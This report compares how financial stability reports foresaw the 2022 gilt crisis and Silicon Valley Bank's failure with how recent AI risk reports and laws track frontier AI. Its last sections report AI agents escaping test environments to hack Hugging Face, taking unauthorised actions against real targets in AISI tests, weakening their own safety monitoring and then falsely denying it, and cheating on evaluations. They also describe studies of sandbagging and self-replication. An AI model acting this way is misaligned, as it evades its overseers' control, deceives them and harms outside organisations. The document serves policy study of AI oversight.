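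Rising interest rates are dangerous for funds that borrow to buy gilts. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of long-dated gilts, £70 million of which it bought with borrowed money. If their yield, the interest rate implied by the market price, rises by one percentage point, their price falls by roughly a fifth. The fund's own £30 million shrinks to about £10 million, and its lenders demand collateral. If it can't find the cash, it has to sell gilts, which pushes the price down further.

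The Bank of England examined this leverage in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2018 and concluded that most pension funds and other investors could meet their lenders' demands if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees the schemes, surveyed large schemes' borrowing in 2019. In its last report before the crisis, in July 2022, the Bank warned that trading had become harder even in normally liquid markets such as gilts, but pension funds' borrowing was not among its main concerns.

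On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by well over one percentage point in a few days. Funds began to sell, and on 28 September the Bank began buying gilts, reaching £19.3 billion by mid-October. Jon Cunliffe, its deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament that without this the funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion in a short time, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day.

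The Bank had found the right weakness four years in advance, a better warning than anything in its 2006 report except the remarks on wholesale funding. But the shock it tested was again too small. Gilt yields had not moved so fast in decades, and testing a rise that large would have looked absurd in 2018. The Bank could still have asked how large a rise the funds could survive, which requires no judgement about what is plausible. The answer would have helped the schemes' trustees, many of whom did not know how quickly they might need cash.

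It was also difficult for the Bank to act, because it does not regulate pension schemes and many of the funds that ran the strategy for smaller schemes were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. After the crisis, it recommended that funds hold enough assets to survive a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, which would have been just as sensible in 2018.

### March 2023: Silicon Valley Bank

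Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when the authorities closed the bank.

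In November 2022, in its last financial stability report before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve judged that US banks held plenty of liquid assets and relied little on short-term wholesale funding. This was true of banks as a group. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, also published a quarterly estimate of the industry's unrealised losses on bonds. In a speech four days before the bank closed, the corporation's chairman put these losses at about $620 billion and said that banks were generally in a strong financial condition.

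Nobody published which banks combined large losses with customers who could all leave at once. Averages hide such banks for the reason Comelli and Ogawa gave about composite indices. The Federal Reserve couldn't have named them without risking a run, as in the example of the bank with £5 million of capital. But it could have published, without names, how many banks would be insolvent if they had to sell their bonds, and how much of their funding was uninsured.

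The Federal Reserve's stress tests would not have found Silicon Valley Bank's problem either. The 2022 test assumed a deep recession in which interest rates fell, which raises the value of bonds. In 2006 the Bank of England had made the opposite mistake, testing a rise in rates when they later fell almost to zero. In any case, Silicon Valley Bank had joined the group of large banks too recently to face a test before 2024.

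The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, which its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, published in April 2023, found that supervisors were slow to appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become and did not make it fix the problems they found fast enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noticed weak management of interest rate risk in three successive yearly examinations before they issued a formal finding in November 2022. Barr also blamed a 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's response to it for relaxing the rules for banks of this size and encouraging less assertive supervision.

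In this case, the institution that published the stability report also supervised the bank and could have forced changes at any time. This weakens the hope, which the study of 24 central banks encouraged, that warnings work once the people who give them have the power to act.

The table rates each case on the four steps of an early warning.

| Shock | Spot | Size | Say | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
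| March 2020 | Partly: funds and fragile markets, but hardly the Treasury trade | No estimate in the summaries | Yes in Britain, though after the good news about banks | The British review had just begun |
| September 2022 | Yes, in 2018 | Test too mild | In 2018, but not prominently in 2022 | A survey, but no minimum safety margin |
| March 2023 | By supervisors, late | Only for the industry as a whole | Not for the type of bank at risk | Too slow, despite full powers |

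Three cases are a small sample, and they include only shocks that happened, not any that a report helped to prevent. None of the three became a crisis as severe as 2008, partly because banks had far more capital and partly because central banks intervened within days.

### What statistical indicators add

Written judgements can change with their writers' mood, which is one argument for indicators with fixed thresholds. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which the study of 24 central banks used to track credit booms. If private debt is 150% of GDP and its long-run trend is 140%, the gap is 10 percentage points.

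The usual method for the trend is the Hodrick–Prescott filter. Writing y for the actual ratio of debt to GDP in each quarter and τ for the trend, it picks the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ[(τ_{t+1} − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_{t−1})]²

The first part penalises distance between the trend and the data, the second penalises changes in the trend's slope, and λ sets the balance between them. The BIS sets λ to 400,000, which makes the trend very smooth, because credit booms can last a decade or more and a more flexible trend would rise with them. It also estimates the trend at each date using only the data available by then, as a policymaker would have to.

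International banking rules use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide for the extra capital that banks build up in good times. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Regulators can depart from it, and the Bank of England sets the UK requirement by judgement.

The credit-to-GDP gap has weaknesses. If a boom lasts long enough, the trend rises with it and the gap shrinks while the debt remains. After a bust, the trend stays high for years, so the gap may not show a new boom. The ratio also jumps when GDP falls, as it did in 2020, even without a borrowing boom. Estimates of the trend also change as later data arrive. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2011 that such revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself.

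This measure also would not have helped with the three shocks above. Neither Britain nor the United States was in a general credit boom, and the leverage that mattered was in hedge funds and pension funds, which the measure doesn't cover.

### Why most signals are false alarms

Even a good indicator gives many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose crises begin in 4% of years, and a method signals before 80% of them but also signals in 20% of calm years. Out of 1,000 years of data from many countries, 40 have a crisis and 960 do not. The method catches 32 of the 40 crises. It also signals in 192 calm years. That makes 224 signals, of which 32 are right:

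0.04 × 0.80 / (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.20) = 0.032 / 0.224 = 1/7

Only about one signal in seven is followed by a crisis. A signal is still informative, since it raises the chance of a crisis from 4% to 14%, while the chance in a year without a signal is only about 1%. But a finance minister who serves for five years will on average see one signal, and probably no crisis, which will make it harder for the next minister to take the method seriously.

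Suppose a stricter version, with a higher threshold, signals before only half the crises and in 5% of calm years. It gives 20 correct signals and 48 false ones, so about three in ten are right. Compared with the first version, it gives 144 fewer false alarms but misses 20 crises instead of 8. The first version is therefore better if a missed crisis does more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm.

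Which is better therefore depends on how people respond to the signal. Asking banks to hold another half a per cent of capital is cheap compared with a banking crisis, so a regulator can afford to do it six times when no crisis follows. Freezing mortgage lending is expensive, so most governments would want stronger evidence first.

The share of signals that are right depends partly on how many years before a crisis are counted. Under the BIS's three-year rule, about 12% of the years in the example would count as coming shortly before a crisis. If the method still flagged 80% of those years and 20% of the others, a little over one signal in three would be right. The figures also probably overstate the accuracy of any method whose designers chose the thresholds after seeing which countries had crises.

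The same arithmetic applies to written reports. Suppose a central bank warns of high asset prices in every edition for 25 years. It will have warned before every crisis but also in every calm year, so a reader of the latest edition should still put the chance of a crisis at 4%, the same as without the warning. The warning is informative only if the central bank is willing to leave it out in some years.

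## Which recurring AI risk reports exist, and what information do they draw on?

Official reports on AI are much newer than financial stability reports. Only the International AI Safety Report and AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report have appeared in a full edition. A United Nations panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and three American states have passed laws that require a state office to write an annual report. These reports draw on less information about AI companies than a central bank has about banks. Banks must send their regulators standard figures every quarter, while AI companies still choose most of what they disclose.

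### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the current one, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it. Specialists commented on early drafts. A later draft went to senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

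The writers decide which comments to accept, and the governments behind the report do not have to agree with it. This protects the writers from the pressure that led some IMF economists to soften their drafts. But a government that never agreed to a finding can easily ignore it, and nobody is required to respond. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

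The International AI Safety Report reviews published work, and much of what is published about the newest models comes from the companies that make them. Its writers run no tests and can't demand information. The report's evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks includes security analyses by AI companies. Its concern about biological weapons draws partly on tests that several companies ran before releasing models in 2025, which could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that reviewed the draft.

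The report also makes no policy recommendations, so it falls short of the IMF's standard that a good warning leads to specific advice. The restriction exists so that governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same summary of the evidence.

A yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field. Between the first two editions, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from ones that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. The team therefore published two short updates in 2025, one on capabilities in October and Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) on safeguards and risk management in November. For the 2026 edition, they dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasts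 may help readers judge the size of a hazard.

### AISI's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. It published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. According to AISI's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had examined over 30 models and until then had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. This is the only one of the reports based mainly on the publisher's own measurements, so it is the closest equivalent to a central bank's own data.

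The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report combines test results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Readers can see how fast models are improving but not always how a particular model did. Central banks are similarly discreet about naming weak banks, although AI models don't face the risk of a run.

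The first edition is now almost a year old, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published newer results on its website, where it does name models. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. It also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that the best recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. These posts report results sooner, but a minister is less likely to read them than a single report with a headline message.

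AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It can download open-weight models without asking and use closed models after release as any customer would, but it needs the company's consent to test a closed model before release. It therefore signs agreements with companies, including one with Google DeepMind on research and one with Microsoft on testing and safeguards. This dependence may affect what AISI is willing to write.

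A law could change AISI's position. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. No law requires a response to the Trends Report either. The UK government has said only that it will use the findings to inform policy and guide its work with developers, whereas the Bank of England must present its report to Parliament.

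The American government can get access to new models without publishing what it learns. *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that before GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July 2026, OpenAI limited it to selected partners at the government's request so that officials could assess it. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott et al., 2026), decided not to release it. The IMF's Early Warning Exercise is similarly confidential.

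### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and asked it for a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel plans to publish its next annual report for a second meeting in New York in May 2027, and short briefs on fast-moving issues before then.

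The UN panel covers far more topics than the International AI Safety Report, including farming, education, human rights and culture. Its main message is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. None of the central banks opened its reports with such a blunt warning before 2008. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable.

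The panel also works from existing evidence and consultations, and cannot compel anyone to give it information. Governments do not have to reply to its report, but they have a scheduled meeting to discuss it. Publishing the report a few days before the meeting keeps the evidence current but leaves officials little time to prepare.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and AISI staff work in its secretariat. If all three publications agree about a hazard, that is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent assessments. The IMF has the same problem when it draws on central banks' stress tests.

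### Yearly reports under American state laws

California was the first state to require a report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer of such models with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

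All developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an immediate risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Neither the legislature nor the governor has to respond.

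The definition of an incident is narrow. Most kinds count only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

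In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks that was a mistake. California's first report under the law could therefore list few incidents or none, even though the governor's office counted dozens of cases that year of models escaping test environments and attacking outside systems. Readers could easily take the low count to mean that few incidents happened.

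The law limits the report in other ways too:

- The companies' quarterly summaries are probably the most useful information the office receives, but the yearly report only has to cover incidents.
- The office must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. So few companies train frontier models that almost any detail could identify one.
- The office has no power under the law to demand further documents or test a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.
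- A company may comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, if the office has approved one, and need not send California a copy.

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives the government some means of checking their claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which is on the government side of these rules, and another has joined Anthropic, which is subject to them.

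New York's law improves on California's in several respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will carry out the law and can write its own rules. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, companies must report an incident within 72 hours and send the office a copy even if they follow a federal rule instead. They also pay the office's running costs.

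From 2028, New York's yearly report must include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with any changes to the law that it recommends. This requirement is broader than California's, and an ambitious office could use it to write something like a financial stability report. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so the office would have to look beyond companies' incident reports to learn about a case like the Hugging Face attack.

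Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's act as the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor, from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, requires the state's emergency agency to publish a report much like New York's by the start of 2029. The auditor can read unredacted documents but checks whether a company has followed the act and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the audit, and the state sees only that copy.

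In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California's government now wants more than transparency. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting proposals include wider incident reporting, compulsory outside testing, and a power to order a company to shut down a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

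### Alerts under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024), by contrast, gives regulators strong powers to obtain information but does not require a regular public report on frontier models. It covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm.

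Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents, test a model itself, and make a developer restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers and fines make information much harder to withhold than it is in California.

A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk in Europe. The panel has to explain its reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. Such an alert comes close to an early warning because it identifies a hazard, goes directly to a body that can act, and does not have to wait for the next periodic report. But the Commission is free not to investigate, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the alert, so outsiders may never learn of it.

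### AI in financial stability reports

Financial authorities watch AI mainly for its effects on banks and markets. The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that most of the board's members were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked consistent data. A main concern was that many firms might depend on a few suppliers of models, chips and cloud computing.

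In Britain, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of responding firms were using AI, up from 58% two years earlier. The Bank can question the banks it supervises about their use of AI, but it does not supervise the companies that build the models. Under a 2023 law, however, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and the regulators can then demand information from it directly.

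The Bank's concern about cyberattacks in November 2026 shows the limits of this kind of monitoring. The Bank can ask banks how well they would withstand an attack by an AI system, but it relies on others, such as AISI, to find out what the systems can do.

### Compulsory figures and voluntary disclosure

The table compares the reports, with the EU's alerts included because they do a similar job.

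| Report | Author | Interval | Evidence | Power to obtain information | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, under a mandate from governments | About a year, with interim updates | Published research, company documents, forecasts | None | None |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | AISI | First edition December 2025; single results in between | AISI's own tests | None; companies agree to early access | None |
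| UN panel's report | Independent scientists | Yearly, with briefs | Existing evidence, consultations | None | None, but governments meet to discuss it |
| California's incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 2027 | Companies' incident reports | Companies must report, but the office can't demand more | None |
| New York's report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly from 2028 | Incident reports and anything else relevant | Companies must report; the office can make rules | None |
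| Illinois's report | State emergency agency | Yearly from 2029 | Incident reports and anything else relevant | Companies must report and hire auditors | None |
| EU alerts | Scientific panel | Whenever needed | Whatever leads the panel to suspect a risk | The Commission can demand documents and test models | The Commission may investigate |
| AI in financial stability reports | Central banks, Financial Stability Board | Once or twice a year for most central banks | Surveys, supervisors' questions to financial firms | Strong over banks, weak over AI developers | Depends on the country |

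Finance has a large advantage in the fifth column. Nearly every American bank must file a call report within about a month of the end of each quarter. This standard form covers the bank's loans, deposits, capital and losses, and the bank's officers must certify it. The regulator can add up the figures for thousands of banks, compare banks, and send examiners to check that the figures are accurate.

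AI companies have no standard form for reporting risks. Even where a law makes them report their risk assessments, each company chooses its own tests and sets its own thresholds. Suppose two developers give their models the same 100 hacking tasks, and each model completes 60. One company set its danger threshold at 50 and reports that its model crossed it. The other set its threshold at 70 and reports that its model is within acceptable limits. A state official who sees only the two summaries would conclude that one model is more dangerous, although the tests found no difference.

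Good data would not guarantee good warnings. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though the Federal Reserve had call reports, examiners and full legal powers over it. But a regulator who knows the size of a bank's bond losses can at least estimate how much harm they could do. Writers on AI often have to estimate the danger from whatever a company chose to publish, so their position is closer to that of central banks looking at hedge funds before March 2020.

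### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading companies have recently given outsiders more access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared the six to resident bank examiners, regulators' staff with permanent desks inside a large bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

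OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers the work of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could make an urgent warning useless, though it would matter little for a yearly report.

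These evaluators can publish their findings, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally secret. The public learned what examiners had found at Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed. METR could publish similar findings about Anthropic while there was still time to act on them, and the International AI Safety Report could cite them.

Bank examiners, however, have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't turn them away or decide which offices they may enter, and their agency can order it to fix the problems they find. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to continue the arrangement with METR. Evaluators might also find the most problems at the companies that have not invited them in. California's proposals would partly close this gap by making independent testing compulsory from training through to release.

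## What have AI risk reports foreseen and missed so far?

Three AI risk reports are old enough to compare with what happened next: the International AI Safety Reports of January 2025 and February 2026, and AISI's report of December 2025. They were right that AI was becoming more capable and more useful to attackers, but they mostly underestimated how fast this would happen. They also gave little warning of AI agents acting against real targets without permission. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps.) In biology, AISI made claims that the best later experiment does not support.

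The table gives each statement one of four marks. "Too low" means that AI went further or faster than a reader would have expected, and "too high" means the opposite. "Absent" means that the reports gave no useful notice of what happened.

| Report | Statement | What happened by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, January 2025 | Progress may stay fast or speed up | It sped up | Borne out |
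| AISI, December 2025 | The length of cyber tasks that AI can do doubles about every 8 months | AISI's next estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models beat that too | Too low |
| AISI, December 2025 | Models struggle with simulated attacks that have many stages | By May 2026 one model had completed both of AISI's simulations | Too low |
| AISI, December 2025 | Open models are 4 to 8 months behind closed ones | The gap in cyber skills was 4 to 7 months | Borne out |
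| International, February 2026 | Attackers use AI mainly to speed up known methods | Such attacks rose markedly from September | Borne out, but without a date or size |
| AISI, December 2025 | No evidence that models copy themselves or hide their abilities unprompted | Agents misbehaved in other ways, against real targets | Absent |
| AISI, December 2025 | AI gives novices meaningful help in the laboratory | A trial found no significant benefit | Too high |
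| International, February 2026 | Evidence of real help in biology is mixed | It still is | Borne out |
| International, February 2026 | AI lacks the numerical reasoning needed to break encryption | AI found weaknesses in an older form of encryption | Too low |

These marks are a little harsh, because most of the statements describe the present. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that its report "should not be read as a forecast", and the Bank of England made a similar point in 2006. But a minister who reads about a trend wants to know what to expect next year, so it is fair to judge the statements by what a sensible reader would have concluded from them.

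Some statements in risk reports cannot be scored for accuracy. Bengio and colleagues presented four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a halt in progress to systems that match people at almost all mental work, and called all four plausible. The scenarios fairly reflected how much experts disagree, but almost nothing that happens before 2030 could prove them wrong. Bengio and colleagues also published some forecasts with probabilities, which are easier to check. For example, AI specialists gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. It is too early to say which group was closer.

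### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a hacking task would take a human expert, then checks whether a model can do it alone. In December 2025, AISI reported that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert over an hour, up from less than 10 minutes in early 2023. The length of tasks that models could do at this success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called that figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter.

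The doubling time turned out to be much shorter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a web post from May, reports that staff had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. This estimate covered the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. It also used a stricter standard, requiring models to succeed 80% of the time, but that does not explain the change, because the earlier estimate was eight months under either standard.

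The choice of period may explain some of it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which timed ten security professionals. Lyptus found that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. A trend that includes the slower early years will understate the recent pace.

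Two new models then exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, although each would take an expert at least eight hours. The tests had become too easy to measure the limits of its abilities.

The estimates are uncertain because AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Leaving out a single model could move the pre-Mythos estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

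The December statement about simulated attacks went out of date even faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested models on a simulated network with nine stages, and success rates were low on the second and third. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. But these networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

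Bengio and colleagues were also too cautious. In February 2026 they reported that agents could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% reliability, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach eight-hour tasks after four doublings, or 28 months, in spring 2028. Models were already completing eight-hour hacking tasks in spring 2026. The comparison is loose because hacking puzzles differ from software projects, but AISI also found a much shorter doubling time, 4.2 months, on software tasks tested by METR.

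Real attacks depend on more than what models can do. Bengio and colleagues wrote that attackers were using AI mostly to speed up or scale up methods they already had. They did not know whether AI had increased the number or severity of attacks, because an apparent rise might only reflect better detection.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

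This fits what Bengio and colleagues had described, including their concern that open-weight models would let attackers work unseen by the developers. But they had not said when attacks would rise or by how much.

AISI came closer to an early warning in its May post, which said British organisations would have to deal with tangible risks "in the coming months" and told them to invest in basic security straight away. The attacks rose about four months later, and basic security was the right advice. AISI's December report had put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, which suggested that models as good at hacking as those of April 2026 could be available for anyone to download between August and December. The attacks rose within that period, but this may be partly a coincidence, since some attackers were using resold access instead of open models.

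The warning still had weaknesses. AISI did not estimate how many attacks to expect or how much damage they could do, and it published the warning only as a web post. The public also learned about the faster trend three months after AISI's staff had estimated it in February.

### How fast a report goes out of date

If a capability doubles every D months and the evidence is L months old, then since the evidence was collected the capability has grown by a factor of

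2^(L/D)

The newest results in AISI's December 2025 report were from the third quarter of that year, so someone reading it in early December 2026 sees evidence that is about 15 months old. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every eight months, it would have grown 3.7-fold in that time. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it would have grown 9.1-fold.

The table shows the growth for evidence of three different ages. AISI estimated the four-month doubling time from METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview included, so applying it to hacking is an assumption.

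| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (AISI's report on the day it came out) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 12 months (the February 2026 report, read in December 2026) | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 15 months (AISI's report, read in December 2026) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 13.5 |

If a reader learns from AISI's December 2025 report that models can do tasks that take an expert one hour, the true figure a year later would be nearly four hours at the slowest of these doubling rates and more than 13 hours at the fastest. The reader can't tell which is right. The choice of rate hardly mattered when the report came out, but the uncertainty grows as the report ages.

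Old evidence is a much smaller problem in finance than in AI. British households' debt built up over most of a decade, so a figure that was eight months old in 2006 was still roughly right. An AI capability that doubles every 4.7 months grows by half in less than three months.

The formula assumes steady growth, but progress also comes in jumps. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do hacking tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. Even if that length had doubled every four months, it would have reached only about an hour by May 2026, when Mythos Preview was completing tasks of eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time at hacking, which would exaggerate the jump, but probably not by enough to explain it.

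The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) fell behind AI progress before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored well ahead of earlier models on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had also done well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

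A model that can complete tasks 13 times as long is not 13 times as dangerous, because some kinds of harm only become possible once a model can complete a whole attack. Growth below that point may add little danger, and then a small further improvement may add a great deal. A reader can therefore use the growth factor to judge how out of date the test results are, but not how much the danger has changed.

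### Agents acting without permission

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported on two behaviours that could help an AI system escape human control. One was self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. On 11 simplified tests of the skills needed, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The other was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, which hides what it can do. Some models could do this when told to. The institute used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose. It concluded that there was not yet evidence of models attempting either behaviour spontaneously.

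The 2026 incidents do not contradict that conclusion, because it covered only two behaviours. But readers could easily have taken it to mean that models misbehaved only when told to. Hurley's 2007 reassurance about American subprime mortgages had the same flaw, because the danger to Irish banks was in Irish property.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent had then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

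AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in AISI's own testing in July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Some of these actions involved deception. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The most serious attempts failed, in at least one case because a person noticed something wrong, and AISI found no resulting harm. Staff wrote that the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

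The figure of 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single agent's sustained activity, and some later agents used what it had left behind. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model accounted for 17 of the 19. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means, though agents also broke the rules in runs without that mistake.

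The AISI blog reports that staff found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. It also reports that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unauthorised attack more often than the company's earlier models.

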